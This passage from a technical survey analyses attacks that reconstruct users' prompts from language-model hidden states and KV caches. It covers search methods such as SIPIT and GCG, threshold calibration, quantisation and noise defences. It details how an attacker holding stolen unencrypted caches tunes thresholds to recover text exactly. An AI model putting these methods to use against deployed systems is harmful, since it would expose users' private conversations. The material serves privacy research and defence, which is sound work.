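|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 2.281 | 1.8 | 6.597 | 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 1.748 | 1.5 | 2.692 | 2.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 18.368 | 2.1 | 20.956 | 2.4 |

Rounding the weights probably does not make prompts easier to separate. If it did, the coarser format should have the larger effect, but in all three models the minimum distances are larger with INT8. The states may have larger norms in the quantised models, which computing relative distances would show.

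They also recovered 50 ten-token prompts perfectly from FP4 versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and present this as evidence that their search is robust to noise. However, the candidates seem to have been run through the same quantised model as the targets. If so, rounding the weights adds no noise, and the result shows only that the quantised models can be inverted too.

The harder case is when the target comes from the original model and the searcher has only a quantised copy. By comparing compressed activations, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly with just two tokens. This suggests that the mismatch between the two models' activations would be well above ordinary noise.

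### Rounding the states

Von Strauss left the model unchanged and rounded its last-token states after computing them. For each layer, he set R to the largest absolute value of any coordinate and divided the range from −R to R into equal steps of 2R/(2^b − 1), where b is the number of bits. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8-bit rounding produced no collisions, while 4-bit rounding produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

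One large coordinate can cause much of this loss. If R is 15, the 4-bit step is 2, and every coordinate between −1 and 1 becomes zero. Two states that differ only in such coordinates become identical. With 8 bits, the step is about 0.12. Von Strauss acknowledges that outliers may make his steps larger and that a separate scale for each coordinate could reduce the distortion. 4-bit storage may therefore not always cause this many collisions.

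The half-margin rule gives a step size that is guaranteed to be safe. Rounding with step δ moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, so it moves a state with d coordinates by at most √d × δ/2. No two states can merge if this is less than half the margin m:

√d × δ/2 < m/2, which means δ < m/√d.

Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so the safe step is the margin divided by 64. Based on the smallest distances found between prompts, the safe step is about 0.00002 at the first layer, 0.002 in the middle and 0.01 at the last. The guarantee holds for 8-bit rounding only if the largest coordinate is less than about twice the margin, and for 4-bit rounding only if it is less than about an eighth of the margin.

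Von Strauss finds that his measurements satisfy the 8-bit condition and fail the 4-bit condition in the deeper layers, where the collisions occurred. But he sets m to his first-percentile distances, which overstate the margin, so his check doesn't guarantee that the closest pairs stay separate at 8 bits.

The states may well stay separate anyway, because the condition is very conservative. Two states merge only if they round to the same value in every one of their 4,096 coordinates. Suppose the difference between two states is spread evenly over the coordinates and the step is 100 times the safe size. Each coordinate then has about a 99% chance of rounding to the same value in both states, but if the coordinates are independent, the chance that all of them match is about 10^−18. At 1,000 times the safe size, that chance is still only about 2%.

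The absence of collisions is a weak test of whether rounding harms a search, because rounding can move a target closer to the wrong string's state than to the true one's well before it makes the two states identical. A searcher who knows how the target was rounded can remove most of this mismatch by rounding each candidate's state in the same way. Some coordinates may still differ, because noise can push a value near a rounding boundary to either side.

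The "full precision" baseline in these experiments uses bfloat16 for both weights and activations, so the unrounded states already contain bfloat16 error. For the largest coordinates, the 8-bit steps are at most about twice as wide as the gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers. The two formats differ mainly for small coordinates, where bfloat16's gaps shrink but the 8-bit steps stay the same width.

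## Setting the threshold for accepting a match

The threshold for accepting a match must be loose enough to accept the true string despite numerical noise, and tight enough to reject every other string. SIPIT, the position-by-position search by Nikolaou and colleagues, makes this decision once for every token in the prompt, so even a small chance of error per decision can make recovery of a long prompt fail.

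### SIPIT as a series of tests

Suppose SIPIT has recovered "The cat" and is looking for the third token.

1. It keeps the recovered prefix, "The cat", fixed.
2. It proposes a token that it hasn't tried at this position, say " ran".
3. It runs "The cat ran" through the model and takes the state at the third position.
4. It measures the Euclidean distance from that state to the third target state.
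5. If the distance is at most the threshold ε, it adds the token to the prefix and moves on to the next position. Otherwise it proposes another token.

SIPIT chooses which token to propose by adjusting a proxy vector with gradient descent and picking the untried token whose embedding is closest to it. Every 50 proposals, it moves the proxy onto the nearest untried token's embedding, which keeps the search stable. Proposing tokens in random order also works but takes much longer. Either way, the number of tests is at most the number of tokens in the prompt times the vocabulary size.

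The order in which SIPIT tries tokens affects only its speed if exactly one token can pass the test. If two can pass, SIPIT accepts the first one it tries, so the order also determines the answer. Accepting a wrong token disrupts the rest of the search, because SIPIT then tests every later candidate after the wrong prefix, and even the true tokens may no longer reproduce their targets.

The published pseudocode doesn't handle a position where every token fails. It adds no token and goes on to the next target state, so the prefix is one token too short from then on. Adding the nearest token, as Słowikowski and Majewski do, keeps the length right but can hide the failure. It is safer to stop and report the position.

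### The range of thresholds that work

The local margin Δ at a position is the smallest distance between the states that two different next tokens would produce after the true prefix. The half-margin rule for SIPIT guarantees, with probability one, that the search recovers the exact string if noise moves no target state by more than ε and ε is less than Δ/2 at every position. A single threshold for the whole prompt must therefore be at least ε and less than half the smallest local margin.

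When the noise is small, the usable range is wider than the theorem requires. If the noise is at most n, the true token's state is within n of the target, and every other token's state is at least Δ − n away, where Δ is the margin. Any threshold from n up to just below Δ − n accepts only the true token. For example, with a margin of 1 and noise of at most 0.1, any threshold from 0.1 to just below 0.9 works. If the range exists, it includes half the margin.

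Half the average local margin measured for GPT-2 small is about 0.9 after the first layer and 2.3 after the last. A threshold should be well below these values, because they are averages over prompts and cover only 2% of the vocabulary.

The exact threshold hardly matters in favourable conditions. When Słowikowski and Majewski recovered a ten-token prompt exactly in full precision, the discrete losses summed to about 10^−11, which corresponds to Euclidean distances below 0.0001. For prompts with an error, the sum was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end, corresponding to distances of a few units. Thresholds of 0.001 and 0.1 would probably have given much the same results. The choice matters more when the target comes from another machine, a 16-bit format or a system that deliberately adds noise.

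### Three ways to choose

The searcher doesn't know the margin along the true prompt in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest two ways around this.

One method is to start with a small threshold and raise it only if no token passes. Saving every token's distance avoids repeating the forward passes. Raising the threshold gradually selects the nearest token, but a large step can admit two tokens at once. For example, if the two nearest tokens are at distances 0.3 and 0.5, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 admits both. The threshold also needs an upper limit, because otherwise some token will eventually pass even if the prefix is already wrong.

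The second is to calibrate the threshold on held-out states whose true strings the searcher knows. The measured noise floor gives the lower end of the range. For long prompts, a threshold that covers 99.9% of the noise measurements is too tight. If errors at different positions are independent, the chance that every true token passes is 0.999^20, or 98%, for a 20-token prompt, but only 37% for a 1,000-token prompt. To raise that chance to 99% for 1,000 tokens, the threshold can reject only about one true token in 100,000. Estimating a rate that low takes well over 100,000 held-out states.

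A third option is to run the whole vocabulary and compare the nearest token with the second nearest. If the second nearest were the true token, noise would have to account for its entire distance from the target. This gives a rule that needs the noise floor but not the margin:

| Nearest token | Second-nearest token | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| within the noise floor | well outside it | accept the nearest |
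| within the noise floor | also within it | keep both prefixes and see which one fits later targets |
| outside the noise floor | outside it | stop and check the model, the setup and the earlier tokens |

The third option takes far more computation. In tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position, so testing every token would take roughly 500 times as many forward passes. A searcher could limit the comparison to tokens that resemble the accepted one, such as other years if the accepted token is "1847". This takes less computation but could miss a close competitor that doesn't resemble the accepted token.

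### How often a wrong token passes

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao et al., 2025) sets its threshold without measuring either the noise or the margin. Its attack reconstructs prompts from a model's cached keys and values (the KV cache), which service providers often leave unencrypted because encryption would be too slow. The attacker needs the cache from only one layer and the weights of the model or a closely related one.

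Luo and colleagues' collision attack works much like SIPIT. At each position, it runs candidate tokens after the recovered prefix and measures how far their cache entries are from the stolen ones. It tests candidates in batches of 256, starting with the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability. A candidate passes if its distance is more than three standard deviations below the average for its batch. They chose this rule because the distances for wrong tokens roughly follow a normal distribution, and the distance for the true token is far below them.

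About 0.135% of a normal distribution is more than three standard deviations below the average, so this share of wrong tokens should pass by chance. That sounds small, but the search may test many wrong tokens before it gets to the true one. If the true token is 64th in line, all 63 wrong tokens before it must fail, which happens with probability

0.99865^63 ≈ 91.8%.

The search has a 0.918^20, or about 18%, chance of getting through 20 such tokens in a row. Most tokens in ordinary text are easier to predict. If the true token were always the fourth candidate tried, the search would get through 20 tokens 92% of the time.

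A random order would be much worse. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 43 wrong tokens would pass the test, and the true token would come before all of them only about 2% of the time. The threshold and the search order therefore have to be chosen together. If each of 20 tokens is 64th in the search order, a 99% chance of recovering them all requires a threshold that passes no more than about eight wrong tokens in a million.

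This calculation assumes that the search takes the first candidate below the threshold. Taking the nearest candidate in the batch instead would avoid many of the errors, since a true token in 64th place is already in the first batch of 256. The rule also fails if batches are too small. In a batch of ten, no value can be more than three standard deviations below the average, so the true token would never pass.

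The normal distribution may also underestimate the errors. Tokens with similar states, such as two different years or two drug names, are often plausible in the same context. A search that tries likely tokens first may therefore soon test the tokens whose states are closest to the true token's.

### What calibration changed

A stricter threshold lets fewer wrong tokens through but rejects the true token more often. Luo and colleagues write the chance of success when the true token is r-th in line as

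P(success) = P(a wrong token fails)^(r − 1) × P(the true token passes).

They tested five thresholds on LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the table, the second and third columns are calculated from the normal distribution, and they measured the last two. BERTScore measures how similar the recovered text is in meaning to the original, and identical texts score 1.

| Standard deviations below average | Wrong tokens that pass | Success at 64th place if the true token always passes | BERTScore, last layer | Average time |
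|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 23% | 0.579 | 1.2 s |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 68% | 0.807 | 2.1 s |
| 3 | 0.135% | 92% | 0.894 | 5.1 s |
| 3.5 | 0.023% | 99% | 0.878 | 12.7 s |
| 4 | 0.003% | 99.8% | 0.727 | 21.6 s |

The calculated success rate keeps rising, but the measured score falls beyond three standard deviations because the search starts to miss true tokens. Each miss also slows the search, which then has to go through the rest of the vocabulary. Luo and colleagues conclude that three standard deviations is best, but in their results the middle layer scores higher at 3.5 (0.820) than at 3 (0.791), so the best setting depends on the layer.

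An attacker who can run known prompts and see the resulting caches can measure the distances for true and wrong tokens separately, then choose the threshold that maximises P(success). Choosing the threshold this way raised the success rate per token for Llama-3.1-8B from 91.84% to 100% on a paragraph from Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", with the true token in 64th place. In the wider test on 1,000 user conversations, the same model's BERTScore rose from 0.65–0.87, depending on the layer, to 1.000 in all three layers tested.

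The improvement was smaller when the attacker had the wrong weights. Luo and colleagues used the original Llama-3.1-8B to attack a fine-tuned version of it. On the Sutton paragraph, calibration raised the success rate per token from 91.79% to 97.82%, which raises the chance of recovering 20 tokens in a row from 18% to 64%. In the wider test, the middle-layer score fell from 0.492 to 0.258 with a threshold calibrated for a true token in eighth place. When they used LLaMA-7B to attack LLaMA-2-7B, a separately trained model, they recovered nothing useful with either threshold.

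They suggest that the middle layer did worse because the true token was further down the list, beyond 128th place. This is doubtful, because the order of candidates comes from the model's predictions and doesn't depend on which layer's cache the attacker has, at least while the recovered prefix is correct. Changing the assumed position may simply have made the threshold stricter or looser.

### Noise added on purpose

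Some systems add random noise to hidden states to protect the text, and a fixed threshold works poorly when they do. Suppose every coordinate of a GPT-2 small state receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The noise vector has 768 coordinates, so its length is about √768 × σ, or 28σ. The threshold must be at least about that large to accept the true token, so the half-margin rule requires a margin of more than 55σ.

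Comparing candidates with one another works at much smaller margins. A wrong token's state is closer to the target than the true token's only if the noise along the line between the two states exceeds half the distance between them. The noise along any one line has a standard deviation of only σ, so if the two states are 10σ apart, it would have to exceed 5σ, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. Even if all 50,256 wrong tokens' states were only 10σ from the true one, the chance that any of them would be nearer to the target is at most 1.4%.

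A threshold would be unreliable in the same situation. The true token would typically be 27.7σ from the target and a wrong one would be 29.5σ away, with both distances varying by about 0.7σ from one draw of noise to the next. A threshold halfway between them would reject the true token about a tenth of the time.

The noise may also be much larger in some directions than in others. Suppose its standard deviation is 10 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The true state is (0, 0), a wrong candidate's state is (5, 1), and the noisy target is (6, 0.05). The target's Euclidean distance is 1.4 from the wrong candidate and 6 from the true state. But the wrong candidate's second coordinate differs from the target's by 0.95, which is 9.5 standard deviations, so it is almost certainly not the source.

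The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. When the noise is independent across coordinates, it divides each difference by the standard deviation of the noise in that coordinate before squaring and adding. Here it gives 0.8 for the true state and 9.5 for the wrong one. The general formula, for a target x, a candidate state c and noise with covariance matrix Σ, is

√((x − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − c)).

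Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, shows how much the choice of distance measure can matter. He added noise along 128 chosen directions to the middle-layer states of Mistral-7B, which have 4,096 coordinates, and had an attacker pick the source from 500 candidate prompts. An attacker using Euclidean distance was right 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% for other kinds of noise that disturbed the model's predictions equally. An attacker who knew the noise covariance and used Mahalanobis distance was right every time, because the noise left the other directions untouched.

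A better distance measure can't make every search succeed. Bell also tested noise scaled so that each coordinate contributed equally to the disturbance in the model's predictions. Under this noise, a method that uses a whole sequence of states went from recovering 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly to recovering none.

The same correction may help with ordinary rounding errors, which are larger in coordinates with larger values. A searcher can estimate the noise in each coordinate from the held-out states already used for calibration. A few hundred strings are enough to estimate a standard deviation for each coordinate, but estimating a full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates takes more than 4,096 strings.

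### Converting thresholds between measures

A threshold is meaningless without its distance measure and the number of coordinates. For states with d coordinates, a mean squared error of E is a Euclidean distance of √(dE). Słowikowski and Majewski's stopping value, a mean squared error of 0.0001, is therefore a distance of about 0.28 in GPT-2 small and would be 0.64 in Llama-3.1-8B. This stopping value is not a suitable noise floor, because the proxy vector only has to get close enough for the right token to be among the candidates tested next.

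Nikolaou and colleagues use two different standards in the same paper. Their figures mark a collision threshold at a Euclidean distance of 0.000001, but their code calls two states equal if they pass PyTorch's allclose test. This test compares two numbers a and b in each coordinate and requires

|a − b| ≤ 0.00000001 + 0.00001 × |b|.

If every coordinate has size 1, each can differ by about 0.00001. Across 4,096 coordinates, this allows a Euclidean distance of up to 64 × 0.00001, or about 0.0006. That is over 600 times the threshold in the figures.

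| Threshold as stated | Largest Euclidean distance, 768 coordinates | Largest Euclidean distance, 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance of 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| allclose, coordinates of size 0.01 | 0.000003 | 0.000007 |
| allclose, coordinates of size 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Mean squared error of 0.0001 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Cosine similarity of 0.999, both states of length 100 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

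The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding of no collisions, since the closest pair in the main sample was 0.001 apart, in a layer where the coordinates are probably much smaller than 1. But allclose is a poor test for accepting a match. A single coordinate outside its limit makes the comparison fail, however close the states are overall. In bfloat16, the test effectively requires exact equality, so it would often reject the true string on a different setup.

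The last row of the table uses the formula L × √(2(1 − c)) for the distance between two states of equal length L and cosine similarity c. At a length of 100, even states with a cosine of 0.999 are 4.5 apart, which is almost as large as the average local margin in GPT-2 small's last layer.

### Why unrelated words can have a cosine near 1

Cosine similarity can also hide differences between vectors when a few coordinates are very large. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999 because the first coordinate dominates both. Without that coordinate, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.

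Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared words by averaging the hidden states at all their token positions. In the decoder-only models, practically any two words, including random pairs, had a cosine of about 1.000. The cause was the first position, where these models often produce a few huge values whatever the token is, so he removed that position from the averages. For comparisons between models, he relied mainly on a measure based on which items are each other's nearest neighbours, since rankings are less sensitive to a few huge values.

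This result concerns averaged states, and a last-token state usually comes from a later position. But if the tokenizer adds no start token, a position-by-position search can still have the same problem at its first step. The first target state may then contain the same huge values as every candidate's state, so a cosine threshold could accept almost any token.

Last-token states can also share a large component, though the effect is milder. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, collected the final states from which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced 50 different words under 17 prompt templates. They were trying to recover these states from the electromagnetic signals of a Raspberry Pi, and found that their recovery model mostly learned what all the states had in common. Subtracting the average state made the differences between words much clearer:

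| | Same word | Different words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original states | 0.822 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| After subtracting the average | 0.551 | −0.011 | 0.562 |

A cosine threshold of 0.6 would have accepted many pairs of different words before the mean state was subtracted, and probably few afterwards. A searcher can make the same correction by averaging the states of held-out prompts at the target's layer and subtracting that average from both the target and the candidates. The threshold then needs recalibrating, because the correction also changes the cosines for true matches under noise.

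Euclidean distance doesn't need this correction, because subtracting the same vector from two states doesn't change the difference between them. Subtracting an average also doesn't help with a coordinate that is huge but varies from prompt to prompt. In that case, the searcher can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation across prompts, or use the Mahalanobis distance if the aim is to account for noise.

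## Why a search returns the wrong string

A well-chosen threshold doesn't help if the search never reaches a string that could pass it. Many of the wrong strings in published work come from the search, not from near-collisions. Some searches stop far from the target, and others match it with vectors that don't correspond to any real token. In a few cases, the search compared only the model's outputs, or no string could have produced the target.

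### Three searches on the same prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues ran three searches on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, using hidden states from GPT-2 small. Ninety per cent of the prompts were meaningful sentences and the rest were random tokens.

| Search | How it works | Tokens recovered | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | one position at a time, likeliest tokens first | 100% | 28 s |
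| Brute force | one position at a time, random order | 100% | 3,890 s |
| HardPrompts, adapted | all positions at once | 0% | 6,130 s |

SIPIT and brute force differ only in the order in which they try tokens. Both keep a token only if it reproduces the target state at its position. They never have to revisit a correct token, so a whole prompt takes at most about a million tests. SIPIT uses gradients to choose the order, so it tries the correct token early and runs about 140 times faster than brute force.

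HardPrompts keeps a continuous vector for every position and updates all the vectors together. At each step it rounds the vectors to their nearest tokens, computes the gradient for that string and applies it to the unrounded vectors. The string doesn't change until some vector moves far enough to have a new nearest token. When a token changes, the states at all later positions change too. The method never tests a single token and fixes it in place, so it can't build on partial success.

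The comparison is slightly unfair to HardPrompts, which was designed to find text that matches an image. Nikolaou and colleagues replaced its objective with SIPIT's distance loss and used SIPIT's step sizes, although SIPIT moves only one vector at a time. HardPrompts might have recovered some tokens with other settings, but it did have plenty of computation, at about 251,000 steps per prompt.

HardPrompts' 0% result is not evidence of near-collisions, because the paper doesn't report how close its final strings came to the target. The brute-force results suggest that they were not close. Brute force rejects about half the vocabulary, on average, before it reaches the true token. Over 100 prompts, it tested about 50 million wrong tokens after correct prefixes, and none passed. In any wrong string, the first wrong token also follows a correct prefix. For a wrong HardPrompts string to match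 the target at every position, that token would have to pass the test that all of those tokens failed.

### One commitment per position

Słowikowski and Majewski also recover GPT-2 small prompts one position at a time, but their method sometimes recovers the wrong token. SIPIT tests a real token after each small update and can test any token in the vocabulary. Their method finishes adjusting its proxy vector before it tests any tokens. It then tests only a limited number of the nearest tokens, called the candidate window, and chooses the nearest one if none of them reproduces the target.

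The proxy starts at zero or at the embedding of a random token. The Adam optimiser adjusts it with a learning rate that starts at 0.05 and gradually falls. A cap on the gradient's length prevents an early spike in the loss. The adjustment ends when the proxy matches closely enough or the steps run out. The table shows how often the method recovered all ten tokens of a prompt. C4 is a collection of web text.

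| Steps | Candidate window | Text | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 10% |
| 600 | 100 | C4 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | C4 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | C4 | about 84% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | C4 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the wider window, but the number of steps also doubled. Their own test of different step limits suggests that the extra steps account for more than half of the gain. They argue that more steps would not help the tokens that fail, because in a run of 2,000 steps the true token never ranked near the top at those positions. But they checked only tokens that were still wrong after 2,000 steps, which leaves out the ones the extra steps had fixed.

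On a shared set of 100 prompts, the slowest setting recovered 96% at 31 seconds per token, while SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token.

### Which tokens fail

The search committed 542 wrong tokens in 450 prompts, and 417 of them were at the start of a word. The most frequent failures were "the", the comma, " and" and " of", while names, technical terms and digits rarely failed. Słowikowski and Majewski's explanation is that common function words have many close neighbours among the embeddings, so the proxy has to be very close to the true token's embedding for that token to be the nearest.

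These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Most tokens in English text start a word, and "the" and the comma are among the most common tokens, so they would top the list even if every token failed equally often. Failure rates for each type of token would show whether some types fail more often than others. The counts also seem to mix first errors with the later errors they caused. About 149 of the 450 prompts had an error, so at least 390 of the 542 wrong tokens came after an earlier mistake in the same prompt.

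Other results do support the crowding explanation. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty with "of" and punctuation in much larger models. Nikolaou and colleagues found that SIPIT recovered random strings of 100 tokens, which contain few function words, in 107 seconds on average, compared with 129 for Wikipedia text and 146 for web text. Recovery was exact in all three cases, so crowding slowed the search but did not cause errors.

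The searches also probably failed because too many other tokens were closer to the proxy than the true token, so the failures were not quite the near-misses that Słowikowski and Majewski take them for. When a search makes its first error, the prefix is still correct, so the true token would have reproduced the target if the search had tested it. With a window of 2,000 tokens, the search can miss it only if at least 2,000 others are closer to the proxy or if a wrong token passes first. The second explanation is unlikely because the mismatch with the target jumped at the first wrong token, which would not have happened with a near-collision.

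### When the nearest token is wrong

A proxy can match the target and still be closest to the wrong token because the model is much more sensitive to some changes in an embedding than to others. Suppose a model turns an embedding (x, y) into the state (10x, 0.01y). The true token, " cat", has the embedding (0, 0), and " dog" has (0.5, 1).

| Input | Embedding | State | Distance from the target state | Distance from the proxy |
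|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Proxy | (0, 1) | (0, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0 |
| " dog" | (0.5, 1) | (5, 0.01) | 5 | 0.5 |

The proxy has drifted along y, which barely affects the model's state, so its state almost exactly matches the target. But the token nearest the proxy is " dog", whose state is 5 away from the target. Running both tokens through the model would reveal the error.

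Real models are also nonlinear, so good matches can lie in several separate regions of the embedding space. Qu and colleagues found that when they optimised embeddings for Llama-7B without constraints, the results were far from the true embeddings. They argue that many embeddings produce similar activations and that most of these correspond to meaningless text. Their claim is about continuous vectors, so it doesn't imply that the meaningless text itself would produce similar activations.

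Their own method makes three changes:

- It adds a penalty for the distance between each proxy and its nearest real embedding, and keeps every coordinate within the range found in the vocabulary.
- It runs the nearest tokens through the model, after the prefix recovered so far, and picks the one whose state is closest to the target.
- It also tests tokens that a separate language model considers likely to come next, which helps with words like "of".

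This method recovered 88.4% of the tokens in airline reviews from activations three-quarters of the way through Llama-65B. The best earlier method recovered 22.8%, but it used a trained decoder, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Dong and colleagues did not run candidate tokens through the model. In their Embedding Recovery method, the proxy embeddings tended to grow longer than any real embedding, which led to wrong tokens. Dong and colleagues therefore added a penalty to keep the proxies similar to the vocabulary embeddings. At layer 8 of Llama-2, where the method recovered few prompts exactly, the date "2/2/2017" came back as "två017", which begins with the Swedish word for "two". Their other method, Token Basis Selection, replaced many English words with Russian and Korean ones at the middle layer.

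If the output contains a foreign word, the search chose it for its embedding, and nobody measured the state the word produces. The word could still be evidence of how the model represents meaning, since words for the same thing in two languages may well have similar embeddings.

### When the proxy never matches

Some searches fail earlier, because even the continuous vectors don't match the target. An older method gives every vocabulary token a score at each position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weighted average of all the embeddings as a proxy for the token there. When Dong and colleagues applied it to layer 2 of Llama-2, it recovered no tokens. The loss settled at about 0.01, and changing the learning rate didn't help. If this is mean squared error, their default, it corresponds to a distance of about 6.4 at each position. That is thousands of times the smallest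 first-layer distance between prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, so the search did not find a near-collision.

Qu and colleagues had a similar result with Llama-7B, recovering 0.4% of tokens at layer 4 and none at layers 8 and 16. They trace the failure to the weights used to average the token embeddings. When 32,000 tokens are weighted about equally, a slight increase in one token's score changes the average only about 1/32,000 as much as changing the embedding directly would. They prove that the gradients for the scores are very likely to be small when the embeddings are small. This may not fully explain the failure, since optimisers such as Adam compensate for gradients that are uniformly small.

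Gradients can also be too large, as they were for Embedding Recovery at layer 8. A searcher whose loss stalls should therefore check the size of the gradients before changing the learning rate.

### How one wrong token spoils the rest

Suppose the true prompt is "The cat sat" and a position-by-position search commits " dog" at the second position. The target state at the third position came from running "The cat sat", but the search tests " sat" by running "The dog sat". This gives a different state, so the correct token may fail. The proxy now has to compensate for the wrong second token as well as represent the third, which pulls it away from the embedding of " sat". The search then commits another wrong token, and the next position starts from a prefix with two wrong tokens.

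Słowikowski and Majewski found that the mismatch jumped at the first wrong token and kept rising. Prompts with errors averaged between three and four wrong tokens out of ten.

Even without these knock-on effects, small error rates add up over a long prompt. If errors are independent, an exact-match rate of 66.9% for ten tokens means the search gets each token right about 96% of the time. At that rate, it would recover 45% of 20-token prompts and 2% of 100-token prompts. The best setting, which had an exact-match rate of 97.5% for ten tokens, would recover about 78% of 100-token prompts. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the proxy converged more slowly at later positions.

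But errors don't always spread to the end. In one review that Qu and colleagues recovered, the opening has the flight number "JP650" as "pp250" and is missing several words, but the hundred or so words after "We was on a very clean Airbus" are exactly right. Their method picks the candidate whose state is closest to the target, so it can still choose the true token when that token's state no longer matches exactly. The results on small edits in long prompts also suggest that the early mistakes probably matter less as the number of correct tokens grows.

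When no token in its window passes and the search must still commit one, it would do better to choose the token whose state is closest to the target rather than the one closest to the proxy. It has already measured all of these states. An even better option is to go back to the first position where no token passed and test the rest of the vocabulary there.

### Swapping tokens to match a single vector

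A searcher who has only one target vector for the whole prompt can't confirm tokens one by one, so the usual method is GCG. It uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, then runs a random sample of the resulting strings through the model.

The gradient gives a straight-line prediction of the loss, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as a token swap. Suppose a token's embedding is a single number x, the model's state is x², and the target state is 9. The loss is (x² − 9)². If the current token has x = 1, the loss is 64 and its slope is −32.

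| Replacement | Loss predicted by the gradient | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 32 | 25 |
| x = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 5 | −64 | 256 |

The gradient ranks x = 5 first because it predicts a negative loss there, which is impossible for a square. This swap actually makes the match four times worse. GCG avoids the mistake by running each sampled string through the model, but it can find the correct token only if that token is shortlisted and then sampled.

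Interactions between tokens can trap the search even when it tests every swap of one token. Suppose two tokens have the values a and b, each either 1 or −1, and the last-token state is 3ab + (a + b)/2. The true string has a = b = 1, which gives a state of 4.

| a | b | State | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −3 | 7 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

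A search with both tokens wrong starts at a distance of 2. Correcting either token raises the distance to 7, so a search that accepts only improvements stops there. To reach the correct string, it would have to change both tokens at once. For a 20-token string in GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about a million single swaps but nearly 500 billion double swaps.

Searches for very short strings can also get stuck in loops. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that GCG tended to do this when searching for responses of two to five tokens with extreme scores from a reward model, which rates how good a response is. Standard GCG moves to the best string in its sample even if that string is worse than the current one, so it can return to a string it has just left. An improved version of GCG was especially important at these lengths. The search targeted only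 an output score, but the same loops could occur with a hidden-state target.

The loss also doesn't favour readable text. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2^312 strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary text carries 5 bits per token, only about 2^100 of them are natural, or one in 10^64. Many unreadable swaps will lower the loss a little, and the search takes whichever it happens to sample. We should therefore expect a search that stopped early to return an unreadable string, and that result is weak evidence about which strings produce nearly the same activations.

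### Unreadable strings with matching behaviour

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) provides the clearest test of GCG on hidden states. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, in this case to make it answer English questions in German. Akar recorded the steered states at four layers for the few template tokens between the user's prompt and the model's answer. He then searched for a 20-token suffix that would produce the same states without steering, using squared Euclidean distance as the loss.

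With a separate suffix for each of 30 prompts, Gemma-2-2B answered in German 87% of the time, close to the 90% it reached with the steering vector itself. Three other models reached 97% to 100%. The suffixes were mostly unreadable.

Akar doesn't show that the strings the search returned are near-collisions. In a run that optimised one suffix for 20 prompts, the distance to the target fell quickly, then changed little after about step 100 of 250. Akar doesn't measure how far apart the states of different prompts are at those positions, or how much one prompt's states vary between runs, so there is no margin or noise floor to compare the remaining distance with.

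Another of his experiments shows that two suffixes with about the same distance can produce different behaviour. Halfway through the search, a larger language model rewrote the suffix as fluent text, and the search continued from there. The distance rose sharply after the rewrite, but ended at about the same level as in the search without a rewrite. On new prompts, Gemma-2-2B answered in German 97% of the time with the suffix from the search that included the rewrite, compared with 73% for the other suffix.

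Akar also optimised 20 continuous vectors that did not have to correspond to real tokens. These came closer to the target than any string did, and at a moderate steering strength they produced German answers 93% to 97% of the time. He then replaced each vector with the token whose embedding was most similar, and the resulting strings produced no German answers. This is the clearest example of projection failure in this literature. A closer match did not guarantee the behaviour even without projection. At a higher steering strength, the continuous vectors did worse than real tokens in one model, which often returned empty answers.

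Starting the search from "Please answer in German" instead of a row of x's made almost no difference to the success rate. Akar concludes that the search doesn't preserve coherence between tokens. But the success rates were already between 87% and 100%, which left little room for a better start to help.

### Targets that no string produces

Akar's search might also stop short of the target because there was no true string to find. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) extends the injectivity proof to steered states and proves that, with probability one, no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly. It leaves for future work the question of how close a prompt could come.

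Mishra and colleagues also ran SIPIT on steered states from three small models. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary states but found no match for the steered ones, even at the first position. When they forced the search to take the nearest token each time, it usually returned the original prompt, exactly or with minor errors.

The true token can be nearest to the target and still not match it. Suppose the true token's state is (0, 0), another token's state is (3, 0), and steering adds (0, 4). The target is then (0, 4), which is 4 away from the true token's state and 5 away from the other. Steering has moved the target farther from both states, but the true token's state is still nearer.

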